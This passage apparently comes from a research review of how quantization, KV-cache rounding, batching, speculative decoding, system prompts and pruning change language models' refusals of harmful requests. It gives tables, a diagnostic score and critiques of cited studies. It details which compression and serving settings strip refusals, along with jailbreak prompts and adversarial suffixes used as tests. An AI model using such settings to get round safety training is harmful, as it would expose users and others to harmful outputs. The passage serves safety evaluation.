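AWQ had nearly the same effect on Qwen as the standard build but no significant effect on Llama. MXFP4 significantly affected Llama but not Qwen, although it raised Qwen's perplexity by about 30%, twice as much as the standard build did. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, but it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. Its slightly larger file doesn't explain the difference, because a build with standard rounding in groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight, and that build raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies by 4.1 points.

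Storing some weights at higher precision didn't help Qwen. Kaya tested a build that stores some attention and MLP weights at 6 bits and the rest at 4, and its shift was +8.0 points. Zong and colleagues' results suggest that certain MLP weights matter most for refusal. This build is a weak test of that idea because it kept only some MLP weights at higher precision.

For Llama, the similarity between error patterns did not reliably predict the shift in behaviour. The GPTQ errors were the most similar to the standard ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.32 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and GPTQ did shift Llama the same way. But MXFP4 had a larger effect with a similarity of only 0.07. One possible explanation is that the shift depends mostly on a few weights, while the similarity covers every weight in the model.

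Quantization methods differ less in their effects on ordinary text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods mostly made large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. Some inputs are therefore vulnerable whichever method is used, much as Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers flip most. This is compatible with Kaya's results, since two builds can affect the same requests but change the responses in opposite directions.

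### When the refusal direction survives

To test whether compression changes the refusal direction, Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, recalculated the direction in each compressed model and compared it with the original. In every case, deleting the new direction removed refusals and adding it caused them. They also counted how many of 100 AdvBench requests the pruned models fulfilled, using a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals.

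| Model and compression | Similarity to the original direction | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, uncompressed | – | 16% |
| Llama 2, 8-bit | 0.996 | not reported |
| Llama 2, AWQ | 0.996 | not reported |
| Llama 2, pruned with Wanda (safety text) | 0.351 | 17% |
| Llama 2, pruned with Wanda (general text) | 0.539 | 17% |
| Llama 2, pruned by weight size | 0.337 | 60% |
| Llama 3, uncompressed | – | 1% |
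| Llama 3, 8-bit | 0.990 | not reported |
| Llama 3, AWQ | 0.994 | not reported |
| Llama 3, pruned with Wanda (safety text) | 0.732 | 1% |
| Llama 3, pruned with Wanda (general text) | 0.902 | 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the original refusal direction, but their figures support this explanation only weakly. Two of the pruned Llama 2 models have almost the same similarity to the original direction (0.351 and 0.337), yet one fulfils 17% of the requests and the other 60%. The study also lacks refusal figures for the quantized models, so it can't show that an intact direction kept them safe.

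The low similarities for pruned models may also be partly due to how the directions were compared. In most of those models, the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model. In the one pruned model where both stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, raises a different objection. A refusal direction is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, so two estimates from the same unchanged model will not match perfectly. The expected similarity between them is about

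1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between harmful and harmless activations relative to their spread. Varshney argues that nobody can interpret the figure of 0.996 without n, and that Chhabra and Khalili didn't report it. They did, however, describe using 128 training prompts of each kind. Putting that into the formula, with Varshney's two ways of estimating ρ for a larger model, gives about 0.967 or 0.987. The published 0.996 is above both, so the objection loses most of its force here.

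Varshney did measure a small change. In a simulated 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction rotated about 15 degrees from the original. The similarity between the two directions was 0.965, compared with 0.980 between two estimates made within the quantized model. Varshney detected no movement at 8 bits.

Quantization could preserve the refusal direction perfectly and still change the model's behaviour. Suppose that harmful requests average 10 on a scale along this direction, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If rounding lowers every value by 2, the averages become 8 and 0. The direction is calculated by subtracting one average from the other, which cancels the shift. The difference is still 8, so the calculated direction is unchanged. But a harmful request that used to score 6 now scores 4, and the model complies.

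### Internal measurements as warning signs

Kaya looked for such an offset by measuring each build's position along the original refusal direction, either just before the reply or just after the forced opening. As the offset explanation predicts, after the forced opening the standard 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had moved 0.80 units towards compliance, and the mirrored build had moved 0.13 units towards refusal.

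Other builds do not fit this pattern. One with Gaussian noise moved 0.66 units towards compliance and MXFP4 moved 0.61, but neither complied more often. On the jailbreak prompts, the standard build moved further, by 1.42 units, but its behaviour did not change significantly. Llama's standard build moved 0.13 units towards refusal, as expected. The build with twice the error moved 0.33 units towards compliance but complied 17.8 points less often. Across all the builds, the correlation between position and behaviour had the expected sign in both models (−0.44 for Qwen and −0.54 for Llama), but only Llama's was significant, and only barely.

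Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ configurations from the audit described earlier. None identified the builds that refused less often but kept their quality scores. The refusal direction had a similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized build, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 60 points.

Another measurement was entropy, which is higher when a model's first token is less certain. If quantization weakened refusals by making that token less certain, entropy should rise in the dangerous builds. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments in more detail, gives figures for each build. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B both lost most of their refusals, but entropy rose by 0.07 with AWQ and fell by 0.39 with GPTQ.

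Kadadekar also identified the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization disturbed these neurons 1.39 times as much as it disturbed other neurons, which suggests that safety behaviour may be more sensitive to rounding. But this happened in both safe and dangerous builds, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and neither do the confidence measurements.

Banterhearts suggests that a longer refusal direction (a greater distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts) makes a model more robust. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most refusals and had a length of only 4.7. But Phi-2 had the longest refusal direction of the six models, at 72.3, and still lost 55 points with GPTQ. These lengths also depend on the general scale of each model's activations, so comparing them across models is questionable.

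### Why audits can disagree about the same model

Decision margins are the best available explanation of which requests flip, and the rounding pattern is the best explanation of which way the refusal rate moves. The two are compatible, because a request near the line between refusal and compliance can go either way, and each build's rounding pushes these requests in a different mix of directions. When the pushes cancel out, as in Kaya's Q4_K_M builds, many labels change but the refusal rate stays the same. The refusal direction may well be part of how changes to the weights affect behaviour, but measuring it doesn't yet predict the result.

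The evidence that the rounding pattern matters comes from two shifts in two 3-billion-parameter models, both under greedy decoding. It is unknown whether the pattern matters as much in larger models. Refusals may have wider margins in larger models, in which case rounding would flip the outcome of fewer requests.

If the explanation holds more widely, "4-bit" is too coarse a label for comparing audits. After GPTQ quantization, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 20.9 points in Kadadekar's build of Llama-3.2-3B, while compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's build of the same model. The two studies used different prompts, labels and software, so the rounding pattern is only one possible reason for the disagreement. But even if the tests were identical, two GPTQ builds calibrated on different text would have different rounding errors. Hong and colleagues found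 that changing only the calibration text shifted some trust scores by more than 5 points.

Rounding patterns don't explain everything. If they make models safer as often as less safe, an audit of many models should find both gains and losses, as Prasad and Pal did. Kadadekar's largest changes, however, were all losses, perhaps partly because a model that already refuses most harmful requests has little room to refuse more. But Llama-3.2-1B's loss of 68 points is nearly four times the largest shift in Kaya's experiments, including those that doubled the rounding error. A loss that large probably has a cause beyond an unlucky pattern of ordinary rounding errors.

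## Does the serving software change safety behaviour?

The software that runs a model can change what it refuses, even when its weights stay the same. The largest measured effect comes from storing the KV cache at low precision, which removes most refusals in some models and hardly any in others. Changing the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together) has a far smaller effect. Adding or changing a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, can also have a large effect.

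### Rounding the stored keys and values

Xu and colleagues tested KV cache quantization on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values. They generated all replies with greedy decoding and used WildGuard to label them. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance.

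The table gives some of their results on the 520 AdvBench requests, along with the overall refusal rates:

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity relative to original | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, rounded cache | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 bits | 1.35× | 63.1% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 91.9% | 88.5% | 5.4% |
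| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26× | 91.9% | 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8× | 93.1% | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1× | 93.8% | 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | about 6,900× | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 1.5× | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 335× | 99.0% | 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 3 bits | 3.6× | 98.8% | 98.1% | 1.2% |

The lowest safe cache precision varies by model. Qwen-2.5-7B starts to fail at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B keeps its refusals down to 3 bits and loses them at 2. Results from weight quantization also don't carry over to cache quantization. In *UniComp*, Qwen-2.5-7B kept most of its safety score with 4-bit weights, but here a 4-bit cache removed nine in ten of its refusals.

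### Lost refusals and gained ones

The measure that Xu and colleagues use counts lost refusals but not gained ones, so it is positive whenever a model loses some refusals, even if it gains just as many. Their leading example of a hidden failure is Mistral-7B, which refused 328 requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those requests, but the published rates imply that it also refused about 44 requests it had previously complied with. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. With a 3-bit cache, Mistral lost 56 refusals and gained about 58. Neither result shows that rounding the cache made Mistral more compliant overall.

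Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a model that lost more refusals than its rise in perplexity would suggest. At 3 bits, it lost 96 refusals and gained about 6, so its refusal rate fell by 17 points while perplexity rose by 26%. Most of the other large losses came with obvious damage to the model. At 2 bits, all eleven models lost a large share of their refusals, and perplexity rose about tenfold or more in each.

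Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits raised its perplexity almost fivefold and its refusal rate slightly. The model also refused 30.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6% before quantization, so the higher refusal rate doesn't mean it was still good at recognising harm.

Qwen-2.5-7B lost other abilities before it lost refusals. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 59.9% with an 8-bit cache, while its AdvBench refusal rate stayed at 99.0%. At 6 bits, the pass rate was 16.8% and perplexity had risen from 6.5 to 1,803, which an ordinary quality check would have caught. That rise is about 277-fold, not 1,803-fold as Xu and colleagues describe it.

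The results for the 4-bit version of Qwen are hard to explain. WildGuard labelled 90% of the model's replies to harmful AdvBench prompts as compliant but 97.2% of its replies to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, the reverse of what a working model does. Human annotators, who counted gibberish as a refusal, largely agreed with WildGuard on a sample of the AdvBench replies, so mislabelled gibberish doesn't fully explain these results.

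### One wide channel

Each key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. Some channels vary much more than others. Suppose one channel spans 20 units and sets the scale for the whole layer. At 4 bits, the allowed values are 20/15 = 1.33 units apart. A channel that spans only 0.5 units is narrower than one step, so rounding makes it constant or nearly constant and erases information that refusal may depend on.

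Giving each channel its own scale solves the problem in this example. The narrow channel's step becomes 0.5/15 = 0.033, so rounding preserves most of its variation. Researchers call this per-channel rounding, while per-tensor rounding uses one scale for the whole layer. Xu and colleagues instead gave each token its own scale in their main tests. A wide channel causes trouble there too, because all of a token's channels share that scale.

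Keys seem to be the main weak point. Rounding only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits removed 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%. The mean squared error was about 35 times as large for the keys. The damage was also concentrated in the first layer. Per-tensor rounding of that layer alone to 3 bits removed 82.9% of refusals.

In all 465 refusals that Qwen lost at 4 bits, the new reply differed from the original at the first token. In Mistral's 50, the median first difference came at the sixth token, and some came as late as the 31st. This fits the idea that Mistral's flips came from small disturbances to replies where the model was almost as likely to comply as to refuse.

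Xu and colleagues also connect the damage to the refusal direction. The rounding error along this direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's most sensitive layer as in Mistral's, but the total error was 4.5 times as large, which accounts for most of the gap. They also describe the features behind refusal as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the activations as a whole. They calculated this range, rather than measuring it, by assuming that these features carry only a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal energy.

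### Three failure types and a test for them

The comparison between the two kinds of rounding is the basis of a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR. A tester first rounds one layer at a time and finds the layer whose rounding breaks the most refusals. The tester then rounds that layer in both ways and calculates

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with per-channel rounding) / (refusals lost with per-tensor rounding)

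In Mistral's most sensitive layer, per-tensor rounding broke 34.2% of refusals and per-channel rounding broke 7.9%, so PCR is 77%. Xu and colleagues use the score, together with the number of sensitive layers, to sort models into three types:

- **Outlier-crushes-safety:** refusal depends on narrow channels, which a wide channel drowns out. Separate scales help a great deal, so PCR is above 70%.
- **Outlier-as-safety:** refusal depends on the wide channels themselves. They already have a scale that suits them, so separate scales hardly help and PCR is below 30%.
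- **Multi-layer dilution:** refusal depends on many layers, so protecting one of them achieves little, whatever its PCR.

The first two types follow from how much rounding error separate scales remove. For a channel of width r in a layer whose widest channel has width R, they remove a share 1 − (r/R)² of the mean squared rounding error. That is 99.9% for the channel of width 0.5 above, but only about 10% for a channel of width 19.

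None of the eleven models scored below 30%, so the second type has no clear example. Xu and colleagues assign Qwen-2.5-7B to that type when they explain one of their results, although it scored 54.5%.

They report that PCR correctly predicted the direction of improvement in all eight models they tested with KIVI, a method that gives each key channel its own scale. This is a weak test, because KIVI never made the loss of refusals worse, so always predicting an improvement would have worked equally well. PCR predicted the size of the benefit less well. With a 2-bit cache, KIVI raised Gemma's refusal rate from 8.1% to 96.1%, but DeepSeek's only from 13.9% to 31.5%, despite a PCR of 87.5%.

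A more demanding test mixed the channels before rounding, which spreads a wide channel's range over the others. At 2 bits, mixing reduced the losses in three models but increased them in Qwen, which had the lowest PCR of the four. This matches the theory's prediction, though at 4 bits mixing helped Qwen.

PCR also has the same weakness as the flip measure, because it compares two counts of lost refusals. It can be very noisy with the recommended 20 prompts. In repeated draws of 20 prompts for Mistral, the middle 90% of scores ran from 0% to 100%. Xu and colleagues advise adding prompts when the uncertainty is large enough to change which remedy a tester would choose.

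### FP8 in a working server

Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They sent it 100 AdvBench requests with the cache stored in each of two FP8 formats. The e4m3 format uses three bits for the fractional part of a number, while e5m2 uses two, which leaves one more for the exponent.

| Cache format in vLLM | Refusal rate | Original refusals lost |
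|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | – |
| FP8, e4m3 | 93% | 7 of 99 |
| FP8, e5m2 | 69% | 30 of 99 |

These are net losses. With e5m2, the model lost 30 refusals and gained none. The simulated 8-bit cache, which used evenly spaced values, lost only 0.2% of refusals, so "8-bit" alone is too vague a description of a cache.

The test used only one model, the most fragile in the study, so it can't show how common the problem is. Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a production default in their conference abstract, but their full paper lists 16-bit storage as vLLM's automatic setting, so an operator would have to choose FP8 in that setup.

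### Discarding part of the cache

Servers can also save memory through eviction, which drops the keys and values of some earlier tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*. They placed about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache.

A classifier trained to detect harmful replies put the model's refusal rate at 99.0% before the change and 99.5% after. A keyword search showed a fall from 98.0% to 80.5%, because it missed refusals that didn't use the stock phrases on its list. A person read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. The model's score on 100 maths questions from MMLU stayed at 50%.

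In a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword count fell much further, from 96% to 39%, while the classifier's figure stayed at 100%. The drop in Qwen disappeared when Chen and colleagues removed the filler or used SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention.

Eviction may still do some real harm. On 200 requests from the official HarmBench set, Qwen's refusal rate, as measured by the classifier, fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, a change that would occur by chance about one time in 30. Ni and Lao (2026) also warn in *AnchorKV* that aggressive eviction can erode a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict this, but they mean that a keyword count is poor evidence of that harm.

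### Batch size at a temperature of 0

Batching can change a reply even under greedy decoding, by changing which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A server may add numbers in a different order when it processes more requests at once, and the order can change the total because computers round after each addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

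Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often changing the batch conditions changes a refusal. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the corrected rate was about 0.16% of safety labels, close to the 0.14% for labels on capability questions. Automatic scoring had first put the safety rate at 0.51%, which suggested that safety behaviour was particularly sensitive to batching. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed replies and found that only 17 had switched between refusing and complying. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misread.

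A larger comparison of 15 models also found no special weakness in safety behaviour. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. More flips were towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81).

The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often its text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is expected, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. Chimeraforge, whose longer report covers the same experiments, notes that the 15-model comparison relied on keyword scoring. If that scoring misread reworded refusals here too, it would inflate both the flip rates and the correlation.

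Kadadekar then tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier. Under vLLM's standard calculations, 22 of the labels flipped again, but none did under a setting that keeps the calculations the same whatever the batch size. Chimeraforge also reports that the wording changed in 25 of the 55 replies under the standard calculations and in none under the other setting.

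The content of the other requests in a batch seems to have little effect on safety, although the test could only have detected an average effect of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards unsafe replies. That imbalance deserves a follow-up, but Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

Larsen found a much higher flip rate at a temperature of 0 and a batch size of 32, but counted any disagreement among five replies as a flip, so the two rates aren't comparable.

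### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a small one to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks these predictions together, which is faster than generating each token in turn. The standard acceptance rule prevents a small model that refuses less often than the large one from making the output more compliant.

Suppose the large model gives a compliant first token a probability of 5% and the small model gives it 40%. The rule accepts a proposed token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the small model's, up to a maximum of 1, which here is 0.05/0.40 = 12.5%. The compliant token is therefore proposed and accepted 0.40 × 0.125 = 5% of the time, the same as if the large model were used alone. Under greedy decoding, the software rejects any guess that isn't the large model's first choice. Some software uses looser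 acceptance rules to gain speed, and these don't guarantee that the output matches the large model's behaviour.

Xu and colleagues tested speculative decoding with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model drafting tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B. When the larger model used a 4-bit cache, refusals fell to zero on every set of harmful prompts. This loss of refusals could not be reliably detected from the usual performance figures. The share of drafted tokens accepted fell from 38.8% to 23.5% at 4 bits but rose to 43.4% at 3 bits, although the model refused nothing at either setting.

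Xu and colleagues' results with a 16-bit cache are harder to explain. Speculative decoding should not have changed the replies, yet the model refused only 63.2% of the direct harmful requests in their own prompt set, compared with 94.7% in the ordinary test. On AdvBench the figures were 87.5% and 99.0%. They don't explain the gap, which could come from an implementation that doesn't follow the exact rule, or from differences in the prompts or the scoring. The results are a reason to test speculative decoding in the software actually used, but they don't show that the method itself weakens refusals.

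### System prompts, chat templates and hosting providers

Xu and colleagues repeated their AdvBench tests with a system prompt telling the model to refuse illegal, violent or harmful requests. They present the prompt as a possible remedy for cache rounding, but their results also show how much a system prompt can do by itself. Their percentages imply that Mistral-7B, with the same weights and 16-bit cache, refused 328 of the 520 requests (63%) without the prompt and 512 (98%) with it.

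The prompt also made Mistral's refusals more stable. Rounding the cache to 4 bits broke 0.6% of them with the prompt, compared with 15.2% without it, probably because far fewer requests were close to the line between refusal and compliance. But with a 2-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost more of its refusals with the prompt (74.4%) than without it (58.1%). Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding distorts the prompt's keys and values too, which adds to the noise.

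Safety instructions can raise the refusal rate less when a model already refuses nearly all harmful requests. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B with a full cache refused 98.0% of harmful requests when given safety instructions and 99.0% without them, measured by the keyword count.

Chat templates can also affect safety behaviour, because the template determines which tokens come immediately before the reply, and refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one. Two programs can therefore load the same weights and receive the same question, but give the model different text to continue.

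Companies that host the same open-weight model may differ in any of these settings. The vLLM results suggest that customers could see a refusal rate of 99% from a host that serves Qwen-2.5-7B with a 16-bit cache and 69% from one that uses an e5m2 cache. For Mistral-7B, a hidden safety prompt could produce a gap of about 35 points without any rounding. These figures come from controlled experiments on single machines, so they don't measure how much hosts differ in practice.

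A customer could look for such differences by sending the same prompts to both hosts with greedy decoding and comparing the replies word for word. Identical replies would be reassuring for those prompts, but any differences would be harder to interpret, because batch size can change the wording even when both hosts use the same settings.

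## What does pruning do to refusal?

Ordinary pruning usually makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, at least once it removes enough weights to damage other abilities. The choice of weights matters as well as the number, because researchers who choose them deliberately can make a model refuse far more, or far less, by deleting at most 3% of them.

### How pruning methods choose

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input, which is why Wanda (pruning by weights and activations) takes the input into account. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give its score for the weight that connects input j to output i:

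Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂, the norm of input j, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a calibration text. For each output, Wanda ranks the incoming weights and deletes those with the lowest scores.

Suppose an output has two incoming weights, 0.5 and 0.1, whose inputs have norms of 1 and 10. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input norm, which gives scores of 0.5 and 1.0, so it deletes the larger weight, while magnitude pruning deletes the smaller one. If a different calibration text lowers the second norm to 2, that score falls to 0.2 and Wanda deletes the smaller weight instead. The choice of calibration text can therefore change which weights Wanda deletes.

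SparseGPT also needs calibration text. It estimates how deleting each weight would change a layer's output, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

Depth pruning deletes whole layers. A common score for choosing them, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. If a layer barely changes its input, its score is close to 0 and it is among the first to be deleted.

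### What the calibration text preserves

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used SparseGPT to delete 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating on 128 passages of text. When the passages came from the web collection C4, the model kept 0.4% of its original coding score. With an equal mix of general, commonsense, code and maths text, it kept 52.3%. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across the four calibration sets. The study didn't test refusals, but like code, they are rare in web text, so pruning could damage them in the same way.

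Chhabra and Khalili deleted half of each model's weights with Wanda, using either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary instructions as calibration text. The choice made little difference on plain harmful requests, but it mattered more when they added adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a search algorithm finds to break refusals. With these suffixes, Llama 2 fulfilled 9% of the requests before pruning, 13% after calibration on refusals and 24% after calibration on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3, the figures were 1%, 4% and 13%. The evaluation set had only 100 requests, so neither gap is decisive by itself, but both models fulfilled fewer requests after calibration on refusals than after calibration on ordinary instructions. Magnitude pruning did worse than either version of Wanda, with Llama 2 fulfilling 35%.

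### An early result in pruning's favour

Hasan and colleagues reported in 2024 that moderate pruning made models harder to jailbreak. They used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights from three 7-billion-parameter chat models, then tested the models with 225 harmful tasks inserted into ten jailbreak prompts. Llama 2 improved most, with refusals rising by an average of 8.5%. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

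According to the paper's introduction, pruning 10% to 30% of the weights improves safety, but in the detailed results safety peaks at 20%. At 30%, Llama 2 was less safe than before pruning. The benefit was tiny on a second set of 5,720 requests, of which Llama 2 refused 5,699 before pruning and 5,706 at 20%. An automated attack, tested on ten requests, succeeded on four before pruning, none at 30% and four again at 40%. Ten requests are too few to establish that resistance to the attack peaks at 30%.

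Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning helps the model ignore the jailbreak text and focus on the harmful task inside it. They rule out a general loss of understanding because benchmark scores barely fell at 20% pruning. But their benchmarks contained no harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The pruned model may have become more likely to refuse any request in that style, as Kaya found with a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B.

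Later work also found that refusal deteriorates quickly past a certain level of pruning. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp change in the safety of a model that reads both images and text when Wanda removes between 30% and 50% of its weights. The study counts incoherent replies separately from refusals, so they don't make the model look safer than it is. Quantizing the model to 4 bits preserved refusal better than pruning did, and only 1.9% of the quantized model's replies were incoherent.

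### Removing whole layers from small models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured refusal and five other abilities in four depth-pruned chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, varying the share removed between models so that abilities would be damaged but still measurable. When they tried removing four of Llama's 16 layers, five of the six abilities fell to chance level.

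The safety test used 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

The test looked for refusal phrases, and nobody checked whether the other replies were harmful, so some of the lost refusals may have become gibberish rather than harmful answers. The phrase detector was fairly accurate, agreeing with human labels on 92% of 240 replies after Dhoka and colleagues fixed a problem with curly apostrophes. The same problem affected the detector that Abbas and colleagues examined.

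The next table compares how much of each model's original score above chance remained after pruning. The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that refuses every prompt, or answers every prompt, gets 50%.

| Model | Layers removed (numbered from 0) | Function calling | Maths | Structured output | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
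|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 and 13, of 16 | 0% | 7% | 6% | −5% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16 and 24–26, of 28 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 and 20–22, of 24 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 68% | 33% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8 and 13, of 16 | 4% | 2% | 49% | 9% | 66% | 64% |

Safety fell far less than maths or function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs correctly). It fell about as much as instruction following in three of the four models, and less in Qwen. These results don't support the idea that safety training breaks first, but they show that a model can lose half or more of its refusals while still following many ordinary instructions. The knowledge figures for Llama and OLMo are unreliable because both models scored only a little above chance before pruning.

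### What retraining brings back

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on about a million tokens of text covering all six abilities. The original models wrote the answers, including the refusals. When each kind of text had an equal share, safety scores returned to between 96% and 104% of their original values, but maths scores returned to only 15% to 38%. More than four times as much training raised maths scores to between 29% and 58% and left safety scores roughly unchanged.

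A restored safety score doesn't always mean the original refusals have returned. Qwen originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. The table shows how it behaved after retraining on three mixtures of a million tokens each. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the published safety scores and over-refusal rates.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score relative to original |
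|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 100% |
| Equal shares | about 99% | 59% | 96% |
| More text for the most damaged abilities | about 68% | 9% | 109% |
| Planned from short trial runs, no safety text | 50% | 6% | 99% |

The last version has almost the same safety score as the original, although it refuses only half of the unsafe prompts, because it gained as much from answering harmless prompts as it lost by answering unsafe ones. SmolLM2 showed the same trade-off. After retraining on one planned mixture, it refused 43% of unsafe and 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% and 21% after retraining on equal shares.

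Refusal of unsafe prompts and over-refusal probably fall together because both depend on a general tendency to refuse. A small model may have trouble telling XSTest's harmless prompts from the unsafe ones. Training it on text without refusals makes it less likely to refuse either kind. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since the version of Qwen trained mostly on its damaged abilities refused more unsafe prompts than the planned version, with nearly the same rate of over-refusal.

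### Pruning compared with quantization and distillation

*UniComp* applied all three kinds of compression to the same two models. The pruned versions lack half of the original weights. In the versions marked 2:4, the method deleted exactly two weights from every group of four, a regular pattern that some chips can use to run the model faster. Performance is the average of four scores (knowledge, multilingual ability, reasoning and instruction following) as a share of the original model's. "Refusals" is the score for refusing harmful requests.

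| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, performance | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B, performance | Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.0 | 100% | 91.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 96% | 87.1 | 99% | 89.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 90% | 88.7 | 96% | 87.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 91% | 87.3 | 96% | 89.6 |
| SparseGPT | 74% | 80.1 | 83% | 81.9 |
| Wanda | 66% | 77.9 | 87% | 85.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 52% | 68.3 | 67% | 79.4 |
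| Wanda, 2:4 | 47% | 59.5 | 67% | 83.8 |
| Distillation (Minitron, fewer layers) | 64% | 36.0 | – | – |
| Distillation (Minitron, narrower layers) | 67% | 35.6 | – | – |
| Distillation (Low-Rank Clone) | – | – | 84% | 81.2 |

Distillation with Minitron reduced refusals the most for a given loss of performance. The Minitron student with narrower layers performed about as well as the Llama model pruned with Wanda, but its refusal score was less than half as high. However, Low-Rank Clone, another distilled model, scored about the same as the model pruned with SparseGPT on both measures.

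Quantization did the least damage on both measures and saved the most memory relative to that damage. 4-bit quantization shrank Llama's file from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB. Ordinary pruning left the file at 15.0 GB, because the software still stored the zeros, and made the model only about 2% faster. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern made the model about 70% faster but did much more damage.

*UniComp*'s combined safety score can stay level even when refusals fall. Llama pruned with Wanda scores 100.7% of the original. Its refusal score fell by 9 points, but it did better on jailbreaks and on harmless XSTest prompts. *UniComp* also reports almost no correlation between performance and the combined safety score (−0.04), but in the table, the pruned and quantized versions of Llama that perform worse also tend to refuse less.

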